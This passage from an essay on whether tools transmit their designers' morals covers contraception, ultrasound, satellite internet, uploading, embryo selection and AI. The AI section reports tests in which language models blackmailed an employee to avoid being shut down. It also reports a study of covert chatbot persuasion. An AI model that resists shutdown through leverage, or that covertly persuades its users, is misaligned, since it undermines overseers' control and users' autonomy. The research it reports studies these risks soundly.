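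Doctors also mattered. Dutch family doctors had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives because existing methods often failed and they did not want to cause more abortions. The pill was reliable enough to overcome that objection, and women could take it for reasons unconnected with casual sex. By 1976, 40 per cent of Dutch women were using it. Condoms had been available for centuries without a comparable effect. Yet the abortion rate hardly changed. One explanation is that accidental pregnancies became less common, but couples had come to expect to plan their children and were less willing to accept unplanned ones.

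Some users wanted the pill but rejected what they saw as its promoters' motives. Nickel and colleagues describe how many Black American women distrusted birth control programmes because of the history of white control over Black sexuality and coercion at some clinics. Critics also pointed to the promoters' links with eugenics, the movement to improve the population by controlling who had children. Yet Black women fought for access to contraception, opposing nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children. They adopted the tool but not the outlook they suspected behind it, which should be rare if premise 2 is right.

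A tool can even help to end the practice it is used for. During the eighteenth century, British gentlemen increasingly fought their duels with pistols instead of swords. Hopster and colleagues argue that this opened duelling to middle-class men, who had no training in fencing, and that duelling lost its prestige once tradesmen could defend their honour in the same way. By the middle of the nineteenth century it had died out in Britain. The historian Robert Shoemaker disagrees with this explanation, because most of the London duellists in his records were still gentlemen. He gives more weight to gentler ideals of manhood and to alternatives such as going to court.

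### Ultrasound in South Korea

In South Korea, the preference for sons long predated ultrasound. Sons carried on the family line, performed the rites for ancestors and supported their parents in old age. Normally about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, and in 1980 the Korean ratio was close to that. As scanning spread during the 1980s, some parents used it to identify and abort female foetuses, and by 1990 the ratio had reached about 116 boys for every 100 girls. Among third and later children in the early 1990s, there were roughly two boys for every girl.

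Smaller families made the preference more visible, because a couple who wanted two children could easily have had no son, while a couple with six would almost certainly have had one without intervention. In 1987 the government banned doctors from revealing the sex of a foetus, and it later increased the penalties. The ratio began to fall in the mid-1990s and was back to about 106 by 2007.

Woojin Chung and Monica Das Gupta analysed national surveys from 1991 and 2003 in *The Decline of Son Preference in South Korea* (2007). They found that son preference was already declining while the ratio of boys to girls at birth was still high. Easier sex selection had hidden the change, because parents who still insisted on a son could now make sure they had one. Chung and Das Gupta attributed nearly three quarters of the decline between the two surveys to changing norms across the whole society, and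 the rest to growth in the urban and educated share of the population.

Ultrasound therefore changed what parents did while their values were moving in the opposite direction. This case supports premise 1 if that premise covers practices as well as beliefs. But it is evidence against premise 2, since nobody designed the scanner to select boys. Verbeek argued that the scanner led parents to see the foetus as a possible patient. In Korea, many parents used it to find out whether they were going to have an heir. The values behind that use came from the families, and those values later changed even though every maternity clinic still had a scanner.

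The figures can't show how much of the effect came from scanners and how much from smaller families, or how much the ban contributed to the recovery. China had the same technology, but its sex ratio stayed high for longer than Korea's. A donor who had watched only the first ten years in Korea might have concluded that ultrasound had locked in a preference for sons.

### Satellite internet among the Marubo

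The Marubo are an Indigenous people of about 2,000 who live in the Javari Valley, in the Brazilian Amazon. Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, began operating in Brazil in 2022. In 2023, an American donor gave the Marubo 20 antennas. Jack Nicas of *The New York Times* visited their villages and published a long report in June 2024.

He described clear benefits, such as being able to call for help after a snakebite, talk to relatives in distant cities and coordinate between villages. But older people complained that the young had grown lazy and were always on their phones. One elder said that the young were "learning the ways of the white people", but still did not want to lose the internet connection. Alfredo Marubo, a Marubo leader, was upset that young men were sharing pornographic videos in group chats, in a culture that frowns on kissing in public.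 The leaders had limited the connection to two hours in the morning and five hours in the evening, with access all day on Sundays.

Websites around the world then turned the paragraph about pornography into a story about a tribe of addicts. *The New York Times* published a second article saying that this claim was false and had not appeared in the first. Enoque Marubo, who had helped to bring the antennas, called the claims untrue and prejudiced, and said they disrespected his people's autonomy. In May 2025 he, the community and the Brazilian activist Flora Dutra sued the newspaper and the websites TMZ and Yahoo for defamation in Los Angeles, seeking at least 180 million dollars. They argued that the original article had itself portrayed the Marubo as unable to cope with the internet. The newspaper called the article sensitive and nuanced and promised to defend it.

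The case is weak evidence about morals. A reporter visited about nine months after the antennas arrived, nobody had surveyed Marubo values beforehand, and the Marubo who spoke publicly disagreed about what had happened. Daily habits probably changed quickly, but it is unknown whether young people's moral beliefs did.

Of all the recipients' comments in this history, the elder's remark about white people comes closest to describing premise 2. But if young Marubo were learning foreign values, they were learning them from the people who made the videos and wrote the messages, and hardly at all from the engineers who designed the antenna. An antenna exposes its users to many people's values at once, including those of other Marubo. A community can limit access, as the leaders did, without redesigning anything.

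The lawsuit is also a reason to be cautious about outsiders' accounts. Sharp expected a society to collapse, and Métraux wrote as if it already had. Ninety years after Sharp's fieldwork, websites falsely reported an epidemic of addiction based on a few sentences about group chats. Outsiders may be quick to assume that a small society cannot absorb a foreign tool, and a donor who relied on such reports would overestimate the harm of giving one.

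### What came with the tools

Societies have seldom received foreign tools alone. In the 1860s, drovers taking cattle up Cape York killed at least 30 Aboriginal people, by contemporary estimates, in a single clash near the Mitchell River. Cattle stations later took land around the lower river. When missionaries arrived in 1905 to found their first settlement in the area, they told the people through an interpreter that they did not want to turn them into white men. In the same speech, they talked about God and told the people not to steal, fight, kill cattle or hit their wives. In Brazil, the Tupari caught diseases while working as rubber gatherers to earn axes, and a large part of the population died.

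People who have lost their land or half their elders will probably live by different rules afterwards, whether or not they own steel tools. Because such losses often accompanied new tools, historical cases tend to make the tools' effect on morals look larger than it was. The axe cases have this problem. The plough study largely avoids it by comparing many societies, as well as the children of immigrants within one country.

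Some donors deliberately used tools to get people to listen to their moral teaching. Métraux quotes Jesuit missionaries in the Amazon who set up forges to attract people and keep them at the missions. One Jesuit historian admitted that the converts settled there for very practical reasons and that the priests could do nothing without axes. Iron tools had no inherent connection to baptism, but people who depended on them had to listen to the priests who controlled the supply.

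A donor that controls spare parts, repairs or updates can press its values on a recipient even if its tools carry none. This route differs from the one in premise 2 and may be more important in practice. Such pressure does not always produce belief. At Edward River, churchgoing dropped soon after the mission lost control of the settlement, which suggests that some of the earlier devotion was a way of getting along with the people in charge.

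Premise 1 still holds, at least for practices, because every case here includes some change in what people did that is hard to imagine without the tool. Changes in belief were less predictable. Beliefs shifted with the use of the plough over many generations, while in Korea they turned against the way parents were using the scanner. At Edward River, the most important beliefs did not change. Scholars and reporters chose these famous cases because something dramatic seemed to have happened, so they are weak evidence of how often a new tool leaves morals unchanged.

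None of them clearly supports premise 2. The pill comes closest, but its users often held the relevant values before they had it. Van de Poel mentions another possible example, a 2014 study by Hansen and colleagues, which found that using laptops moved children in Ethiopia towards gender equality in their values. Many laptop donors would welcome that result, but a comparison with children who had no laptop cannot show that the designers' values were transmitted. Showing that would require comparing laptops from donors who disagreed about gender equality.

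## What mind uploading and biotechnology would bring with them

Mind uploading has no history to examine, and powerful biotechnology has only a short one. But before anyone could use either, someone would have to decide practical matters such as who may switch off an upload or which traits appear on an embryo report. Many of these decisions are moral ones. If the donor makes them while building the technology, the recipient gets the donor's moral choices along with it.

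Nobody has built an upload, so what follows about uploads is speculative. Scientists have mapped every connection between the 302 neurons of one roundworm species, but doing the same for a human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, is far beyond present means, according to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) gives the cost of mapping as falling from about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 towards about $1 by 2030. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost roughly $86 billion. The map would show only how the neurons connect, and a working copy would also need recordings of the brain in action.

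### The settings on an upload

The designers would have to decide how accurate a copy needs to be. An upload would be a brain emulation, which *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* describes as matching a brain "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". More detail takes more resources to record and run. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes using tests of what the model can do to guide that trade-off.

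Choosing the tests means deciding what matters in a person. A donor that prizes individual choice might check that an upload still makes up its own mind, while one that prizes obedience might check that it still defers to its elders. Each would keep repairing its model until the model passed, and both might fail to notice that an uploaded village healer could no longer enter a trance. The designers' control would have limits, though. In *The Age of Em*, a book forecasting a society of uploads, or "ems", Hanson (2016) expects brains to remain too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them beyond a small set of tweaks.

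Somebody must also hold the controls that pause, reset, edit and delete a mind. Suppose a young man uploads and later loses his faith. His father has a saved version from the year before, still devout, and wants to restore it. If the donor that prizes obedience gave the reset key to the head of each household, the father could do so, and the restored son would probably thank him. The other donor would have given the only key to the son. In this nearly pure case of designer transmission, the donor's design settles whether a grown son has a right to change his mind about the gods, a question the recipient's law may never have addressed.

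Values can still become locked in when each person controls changes to their own mind. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn that people may alter their own motives without foreseeing the drawbacks, and then no longer want to change back. One safeguard they suggest is to let an earlier saved version of a mind observe the results and veto the change. If the son had edited away his fear of the gods, the devout version of him would have the veto. This safeguard may be wise, but it favours the values a person started with.

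Mind uploading raises the question of whether deleting a copy of a person counts as killing. Hanson expects uploaded minds, which he calls ems, to make short-lived copies of themselves at the start of a workday and to end or retire them at its close. An em would think of this as choosing not to remember a day's work, but farmers in a village that received the technology might call it killing a man every evening. A donor that shipped its machines with workday copies switched on would have sided with the ems, and a village that had relied on the machines for ten years would find it awkward to change its mind.

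Whoever owns the computer an upload runs on has the power of life and death over that upload. The farmers' law may specify which goods a creditor can seize, but it won't cover whether a creditor can switch off an upload that has fallen behind on rent. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an owner could imprison, copy or murder minds inside a private computer without anyone outside knowing. They want society to be able to inspect such machines, perhaps by sending in a digital inspector that reports any crime and forgets everything else it saw. Some people would accept this as they accept child protection, while others would regard it as a search of their homes. If only the donor can make the chips, it may end up controlling the computers that all uploads depend on, whatever the recipient's law on ownership.

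### A town with 2,000 copies

Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a person's copies count as one person or many. The answer affects who keeps the house, who is still married, and whom to punish for a crime that one copy committed. *If Uploads Come First* raises the possibility of holding every copy responsible for what any of them does, with insurance to cover the fines. The stakes are clearest in voting, where the answer determines how many votes the copies get.

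If one resident of a town of 1,000 people made 2,000 copies of herself and every mind had a vote, she and her copies would cast 2,001 of the 3,000 votes. That is just over two thirds, which in many countries would be enough to rewrite the constitution. She would need only 999 copies for a majority. Her neighbours could regain control by copying themselves, and elections would then depend on who made the most copies.

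Now suppose that each person who was born has one vote, shared by all copies of that person. The potter's family has one vote out of 1,000. *3. Uploading*, part of an online series on AI and ethics, defends this rule as the one that fits the human sense of fairness. The rule protects the 999 neighbours completely, but it gives two thirds of the minds in the town only 0.1% of the vote. That may seem fair at first, when the copies agree about everything, but they will still share one vote twenty years later, when some of them will have become smiths, married and fallen out with one another.

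Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the making of minds. The town could license copies, much as countries admit immigrants, and give a full vote to each one it approved. Hanson thinks that weighting votes by the speed at which each mind runs could work, although it would require intrusive monitoring. But the cost of running an uploaded mind rises in proportion to its speed, so the weights would roughly follow people's spending on hardware. If the potter could afford to run her copies at ten times human speed, she and they would have about 95 per cent of the vote.

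This problem would arise whichever donor supplied the machine, because minds would be easy to copy. The donor could let the town decide how to solve it, as long as the software recorded which minds were copied from which. Without those records, nobody could enforce a rule that copies must share a vote.

### Who gets copied

Copying could change a society's values even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose an upload's computer and power cost 5 coins a day. The potter will copy herself as long as each copy can earn at least 6 coins a day. A rival potter requires 10, because he wants every copy to have its afternoons free. At first a potter can earn 12 coins a day, so both of them make copies. As the copies crowd the market, pay falls to 10 and he stops, but she continues until it reaches 6. By then nearly all the town's potters are copies of her, and they value free afternoons less than he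 does.

Hanson's 1994 essay makes this argument about a contract lawyer. Uploads would pass their values to their copies much more reliably than parents pass theirs to children, so this kind of selection could work quickly. Lenders would speed it up, because to get their money back they would look for capable people with extreme and pliable values and pay to copy them.

*The Age of Em* describes a world in which most wages go to the thousand most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original person. Pay falls close to the cost of hardware, and Hanson expects poorer people to hold what he calls farmer values, with more regard for honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work, and less for leisure and variety. The million farmers presumably hold many of these values already. If the donor prized individual choice, its gift might therefore move the recipient further from the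 donor's outlook, the opposite of what premise 2 predicts.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), objected that Hanson often predicts how ems will behave from how people usually behave, while also saying that only a tiny, hand-picked sample of people will be copied. Caplan asked why that sample would not consist of the most "robot-like" humans. His objection weakens Hanson's predictions about religion and marriage, but it still assumes the selection effect. A more serious problem is the book's assumption that AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation, so uploads might find little paid work, and wages would then have less influence on who was copied.

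The effect also depends on rules that somebody has to choose. Hanson mostly assumes competitive markets and light regulation, and a cap on copies would prevent most of the effect. The order of scanning matters too, because the earliest uploads would have more experience and a proven record. In the 1994 essay, billions of copies of the first few dozen might fill almost all the jobs. If a donor arrived with uploads of its own skilled workers, the villagers' copies could be left with nothing to do. Most minds in the society would then descend from the donor's people, even though no designer had written a value into the software. A donor that wanted to avoid this would bring a machine with no uploads on it and ask the recipient to set a limit on copying before the first scan.

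If uploading works, most of its effect on morals would probably be tool-induced, since any machine that copies minds cheaply raises the same questions about votes, wages and punishment. The designers' own morals would most influence the tests for a good copy and the choice of who controls the machine. If the donor left that choice to the recipient, the recipient would have to make it before anyone had experienced being an upload, because somebody must be able to stop a mind that is in agony.

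### Traits on a menu

Biotechnology that selects or alters children is a nearer prospect than mind uploading. In embryo selection, a clinic fertilises several eggs, tests a few cells from each embryo and transfers one embryo to the womb. Parents can select only for traits on the clinic's report. A donor's report might cover heart disease, height and likely years of schooling. The farmers might care more about a good singing voice or patience with oxen, but the report won't include those traits if nobody in the donor's society measured them.

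A report predicting a child's health would change moral expectations whichever conditions it listed. A weak heart is bad luck when parents have no way to foresee it, but once they can, neighbours may ask why they didn't check. The values of whoever supplied the technology affect which misfortunes become somebody's fault, but the tool itself causes the shift from luck to fault.

Calling a trait a disease is a stronger judgement than listing it. In 2002 *The Washington Post* reported on Sharon Duchesneau and Candace McCullough, a deaf American couple who wanted a deaf child. Sperm banks turned away donors who had been born deaf, so the couple asked a deaf friend with five generations of deafness in his family to donate. They saw being deaf as belonging to a community with its own language. Critics said the couple had deliberately narrowed their child's opportunities. Since 2008, British law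 has barred clinics from preferring an embryo with a serious abnormality to one without. Deaf campaigners opposed the rule.

How much deafness limits a person's life depends partly on whether the people around them sign. In *Everyone Here Spoke Sign Language* (1985), the anthropologist Nora Ellen Groce described Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts where about one person in 155 was born deaf in the nineteenth century. Hearing islanders signed too, and deaf people farmed, fished, married and held office much like anyone else. If the farmers lived in a village like that, a donor's report that listed deafness as a disease would contradict their own experience. But even where everybody signs, deafness makes it harder to hear a shouted warning.

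Parents who refuse an effective treatment for their child's deafness need a better defence than parents who select a deaf embryo. A child born from the selected embryo can't complain that the parents should have picked another, because the other embryo would have become somebody else, whereas treatment changes the prospects of one particular child, who could later resent having missed it. In a Chinese trial reported in 2024, five of six children born deaf through faults in a single gene gained hearing after gene therapy. A donor could supply this therapy without ruling on whether deafness is a disease, by explaining what it does and letting deaf and hearing villagers argue about when to use it.

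### Scores made for somebody else

No single gene decides most traits, so clinics use polygenic scores, which add up the tiny effects of thousands of DNA variants. Researchers estimate those effects by comparing the DNA and traits of very large numbers of people. Most of the variants in a score are markers that have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited together with nearby variants that do. A marker that predicts a trait well in one population may predict it poorly in another. Some variants are also common in one place and rare elsewhere.

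Most of the data in genomic studies come from people of European descent. *A Roadmap to Increase Diversity in Genomic Studies* (Fatumo et al., 2022) puts their share of participants at about 86 per cent, against 1.1 per cent for people of African descent. In *Portability of 245 Polygenic Scores*, Privé and colleagues (2022) built scores from British volunteers' data and tested them on other people living in Britain. The scores explained about 65 per cent as much of the variation among people of Indian ancestry as among north-western Europeans. The figure was 49 per cent for people of Chinese ancestry and 18 per cent for people of Nigerian ancestry. Methods that pool data from several populations have narrowed the gap but not closed it.

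The loss in practice is a little smaller than those percentages suggest, because the gain from choosing an embryo is proportional to the square root of the variation that the score explains. Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, calculated that picking the top-scoring embryo for height would gain about 2.5 centimetres over the average embryo, using the scores of the time. If the farmers were as genetically distant from the donor as Nigerians are from the British, the gain would be about one centimetre.

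Mostafavi and colleagues (2020) found that the accuracy of some genetic scores varied with age, sex and income even among people of the same ancestry. A height score based on well-fed adults may therefore be a poor guide for villagers who go hungry in spring. A score for years of schooling makes even less sense for the farmers, because it reflects whatever helped people stay in the donor's schools, and the farmers have no schools. They would need half a million volunteers, half their population, to make their own scores on the scale of UK Biobank, the British project that supplied Privé's data.

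Values enter a score when somebody decides what to measure. If parents came to judge their children by the schooling score, the donor's idea of a promising child would have spread, even though the score predicted very little. Inaccuracy mainly makes a score a bad product, and using an inaccurate score need not move anyone towards the donor's morals.

Developing a treatment to extend life would require fewer moral decisions than developing uploading. Like uploading, it would upset inheritance. If sons now inherit land at about thirty, a treatment that gave their fathers sixty more healthy years would keep them waiting until about ninety. The village would also have to decide whether a marriage vow made at twenty should bind for a century. This is also speculative, but the pressure on these customs would be the same whichever donor made the drug. This comparison leaves aside how undying rulers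 might affect the permanence of a society's values.

### Uplifting another species

The donor's power is greatest when it designs the recipient's mind. Dvorsky's *All Together Now* (2006) argues that once people can do this for great apes and other intelligent animals, they will have a duty to. It starts from the claim that apes are persons, because they are self-aware and have emotions, empathy and some capacity for language. It then borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for society if they did not know their own place in it, their talents or even their psychology. Rawls thought they would protect whoever ended up worst off.

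Dvorsky adds that they should not know their species either. Someone who might turn out to be a chimpanzee in an advanced human civilisation would want chimpanzees to have access to whatever they needed to take part in it. Greater intelligence would then be one of the basic goods that a just society has to share out, and keeping it for humans would be unfair.

Nobody can explain uplift to a chimpanzee, so Dvorsky uses the same thought experiment to infer that it would consent if it could reason freely, much as people infer consent for babies. A practical test, "uplift sampling", has also been proposed, which would involve raising the intelligence of a few animals and asking them whether the change was desirable. Dvorsky wants apes to have legal personhood before they are uplifted, partly to stop anyone from engineering "happy slaves" that do dangerous or degrading work without minding it.

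*Uplift ethics and transhuman hubris* (2011) turns Dvorsky's claim about personhood against him. If apes are persons, they have a right not to have a new way of life forced on them. If they are not, the case for uplift assumes that human minds are better. Colonial powers also described their civilising missions as compassionate. Dvorsky answered that uplift was compassionate in the same way as rescuing someone from extreme poverty, and challenged critics to go and live in the forest. That reply is weak, because a human's misery in the forest is poor evidence that chimpanzees are miserable there. The comparison with babies is better, because parents do make enormous decisions for children who can't consent. But a baby will grow into an adult with or without any particular decision, whereas a chimpanzee left alone will never become the uplifted being whose agreement Dvorsky infers.

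Uplift sampling has a related flaw, because the uplifted animals would judge the change with minds that the donor had designed. The happy slaves would also approve of the change made to them. Bostrom and Shulman make a similar point about AI systems, whose consent is a poor safeguard when somebody has engineered it. The farmers can at least refuse a clock or a vaccine with minds that the donor did not design.

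Gene editing has revived the debate, and Pozzebon (2025), in *Ethical Issues as the Philosophical Debate on Animal Cognitive Enhancement Continues*, returns to the lack of consent. Editing embryos would spare living apes, but it would also remove one of Dvorsky's defences. Dvorsky argues that an uplifted animal could remain the same individual by remembering its earlier life, as adults remember childhood, but an ape edited as an embryo would have no earlier life to remember.

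The 2011 critic would accept a gentler version of uplift, in which people left harmless brain-boosting headsets where apes could find them, try them and take them off. An ape that kept returning to its headset would be showing its own preference, at least until the headset began to change what it wanted. The donor could also try to raise intelligence without changing temperament, so that the result depended less on the donor's tastes. Even so, the first uplifted chimpanzees would have no older generation of their own kind who could talk to them, so they would have to learn language, and probably their first ideas of right and wrong, from the humans who had made them.

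## Whose values AI systems carry to their users

Early forms of AI can be tested, unlike uploads or uplifted apes, because hundreds of millions of people already use them for therapy, political opinions and advice on how to treat others. Premise 2 looked strongest for such tools, but it would still fail if designers couldn't give a system their values, if the system expressed somebody else's, or if people kept their own morals after years of using it.

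### How values enter a language model

The AI behind a chatbot is a language model, a program that learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word. Developers call this first stage of training pretraining, and it gives the model moral habits before anyone tries to teach it any. If most stories about arranged marriages in the text end with the bride running away, the model will tend to continue a new story the same way. As *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, most of the text is English from the internet, so models absorb the social norms and political leanings of the people who write there.

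Next, human raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The company trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the chatbot until its answers get high scores from that model. Suppose the donor that prizes obedience hired its own citizens as raters. They would probably prefer an answer that told the young woman to accept her parents' choice of husband, and the chatbot would learn to give that answer even if the company had no policy on marriage.

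Some companies also write down the principles they want a model to follow. Claude's constitution, for example, sets out how Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wants Claude to act and why. A model can learn such principles from large numbers of documents written to discuss them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models such documents before the usual training in good behaviour. Two models that then had identical training could end up with different values, depending on which principles the documents had described. This resembles the imaginary case of two donors who supply the same tool, and here the designer's choice affected the model's values, though not necessarily its users'.

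A donor chooses its own principles, but chatbots also learn from what millions of people have written online, which the donor has little control over. A chatbot can therefore carry values that its makers never held, or that they held without noticing, as the manufacturers of early colour film did.

### Whether designers get the values they want

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one test, a model with the goal of serving American interests learned from a company's emails that an employee was about to wipe it and was having an affair. Models that blackmailed the employee often reasoned that they could not serve American interests if they were shut down.

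Anthropic had not wanted Claude to do this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main cause was that nearly all of Claude's training in good behaviour had used ordinary conversations, while the tests required it to act on its own. It seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about untrustworthy machines. One sign of this was that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the test scenario was not named Claude.

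The obvious remedy was to train the model on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well. Across three tests, which gave the model chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, this lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well lowered it to about 3 per cent. But training on scenarios so similar to the tests may do little for behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios.

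Less direct training generalized better. The researchers wrote conversations in which an AI gives thoughtful advice, in line with the constitution, to a person facing an ethical dilemma. Although the AI in these conversations never faced the dilemma itself, they reduced the model's own misconduct as much as the largest set of scenarios did, using about a twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better in a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

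In these results, the training that best improved the model's conduct consisted of moral advice based on its makers' principles. A careful donor that wanted to give the farmers a safe AI would therefore have a reason to instil more of its own ethics, including in the AI's answers to people who ask how to live. Much of this would be uncontroversial, since the farmers presumably disapprove of blackmail too. But teaching the AI how to think about ethical problems in general would also affect its advice about marriage, where the farmers might not share the donor's views.

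Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to give a model the intended values and conduct, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder for a developer to notice that the training has failed.

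So designers can push a model towards the values they want, but the effect may weaken in unfamiliar settings. A farming village with its own religion and law would be extremely unfamiliar. If the model fell back on its pretraining there, as Claude apparently did in the blackmail tests, its answers would reflect the donor's constitution less and text from the donor's internet more. This is an extrapolation, because the tests covered an AI's own misconduct, not its opinions about family life.

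### Whose values models express abroad

Researchers usually study this by asking a model the same questions as a survey of the public. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses ten questions from the Integrated Values Surveys, on matters such as religion and respect for authority, and the average answers from 88 countries. A statistical method reduces each set of ten answers to two numbers, which place the countries and the models on the same map. Since small changes in a model's instructions can change its answers, the researchers asked each of 12 models the questions under many different wordings.

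In an early evaluation of five GPT models, made by the American company OpenAI, all five expressed values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports that telling the later versions to answer as a person from a particular country brought them closer to that country's real answers for 71 to 81 per cent of countries, but did not entirely remove the Western leaning.

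*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models given generic instructions still had a single Western-leaning profile. Better instructions improved the average fit, but some made the fit worse for particular countries. A donor that tuned its chatbot to suit most of its recipients might not notice that the chatbot had become less suitable for the farmers.

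An average can also hide disagreement within a country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) therefore compares the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers. It uses 101 questions in seven languages and covers 13 countries, including Egypt, India and Kenya. In the village, the young woman and her parents may disagree about marriage. A chatbot that always gave the average villager's answer would match the survey average but always favor the parents' view.

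If designers determine a model's values, Chinese and American models should differ. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) tested this with statements from debates and scored the models on Hofstede's dimensions, a set of scales for comparing national cultures. In English, the American models GPT and Llama scored close to American values. In Chinese, the Chinese model Qwen was close to Chinese values on every scale, but DeepSeek, also a Chinese model, was not. It even scored highest of all the models on indulgence, which measures how freely a society lets people enjoy themselves.

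One suggested explanation is that DeepSeek's makers had foreign users in mind. If so, the result reflects what the company expected its customers to like, which premise 2 does not cover. A donor with something to sell might also cater to what it expects the farmers to like. The comparison also changes the maker and the language together, so part of the gap between Qwen and GPT may come from differences between Chinese and English text rather than from the companies.

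A more basic limit of these tests is that a survey answer is only a rough guide to what a chatbot will tell somebody with a problem. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* leaves open whether its results extend beyond questionnaires. A model might rate obedience to parents highly in a survey and then advise a young woman to do what she wants even if her parents object.

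For the farmers, there would be no survey to compare with and hardly any text in their language. A model told to answer like one of them would have to rely on what outsiders had written about them, perhaps a few traders' letters and a missionary's diary. Even a donor with the best intentions could end up sending back a foreigner's idea of the village.

### Suggestions that change how people write

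A chatbot's leanings matter for premise 2 only if they affect its users. They could affect a person's style, opinions or values, and these can change separately. A farmer might start writing brisker letters, or come to support a tax on salt, without changing his beliefs about his duties to his family.

The best evidence on style comes from Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short pieces in English. Three were about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and the fourth was an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. Roughly half the participants saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed and could accept one with a keypress.

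An AI model can default to American suggestions without anyone intending it. In one study, the model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival was always Christmas, though the researchers had not asked for American suggestions. It offered Indian suggestions only after the writer typed something that pointed to India.

About half of the text in the Indian participants' essays came from the suggestions. Their writing shifted towards American writing more than the Americans' shifted towards Indian writing, though both shifts were small. To see how much difference remained, the researchers trained a simple program to guess the writer's country. On the leave requests, it was right 83 per cent of the time without AI suggestions and 60 per cent with them. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55 per cent of the time. Corrected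 grammar does not explain the result, because the suggestions did not significantly reduce the Indian writers' errors.

Some of the content changed too. One person who wrote about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their family. Essays written with suggestions tended to mention sweets, presents and family gatherings, which would suit almost any festival. Sushi appeared as the favourite food in three Indian essays with suggestions and in none without. Indian participants chose an Indian public figure 54 per cent of the time without suggestions and 44 per cent with them, but the groups were too small for that difference to mean much.

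The suggestions cut the time Indian participants spent on each essay by about a third. This gives people a reason to accept wording that doesn't quite fit, especially when they are writing in a second language. Using their own language might not solve the problem, since Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained and questioned in Arabic still showed a Western bias. Essays also became more alike within each country, which could affect whether a society's values can change later.

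None of this shows that anybody's values changed. A person may accept a suggested sentence about sushi to finish a paid task without coming to prefer sushi. The participants did complete a questionnaire about their values, but the researchers used it to confirm that the Indians and Americans differed, and did not test whether the suggestions had changed anyone's values. The Indian participants were also unusual. They worked online in English, 85 per cent had a university degree, and they may have known American culture better than most Indians do. People with less exposure to it might resist the suggestions more, or be less likely to notice that they were foreign.

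### Eight weeks of covert argument

Opinions are easier to measure, and *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a deliberate attempt to change them. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks, they switched some participants, without telling them, to a version instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. They chose the subject partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it.

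After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction. The margin of error includes zero, although a more sensitive three-question scale detected a very small effect. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and then a single conversation with an AI that openly argued with them moved their opinion by 21 points.

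Part of the reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the conversations, and four in ten of its users never saw it mentioned. But people who did receive the arguments hardly changed their views. A passing mention was about 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose conversations gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject received more arguments but were no more persuaded.

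For the farmers, the worry is what would happen over a generation. If opinion had moved a little further each week, results from eight weeks would be a poor guide to the effect over thirty years. Velez and colleagues asked everyone one of their questions every week and found no clear sign that the effect was growing. The effect looked somewhat larger among people whose conversation had offered an opening within a day of the final survey. That could mean that it fades quickly, but those people were not a random group.

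The villagers would differ from these voters in two ways that would have opposite effects. They would have much firmer views about marriage than Americans have about basic income, which should make them harder to sway. But they would also bring up marriage themselves. If a young woman asked a chatbot whether to marry, its whole answer would be about the question that matters to her. Her conversation would resemble the open argument more than the passing mentions, except that the chatbot need not be trying to persuade her of anything.

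The Americans could also compare what they heard with newspapers, friends and other chatbots. Those who received the covert arguments were a little more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. A company that pushes its views too hard may therefore lose customers, but a donor that supplies the only AI in a region has no competitor to lose users to.

### Opinions and values

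AI systems are better than people at open persuasion in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants in which AI systems competed against experts, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems won reliably, even when the experts chose their issues and prepared in advance. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

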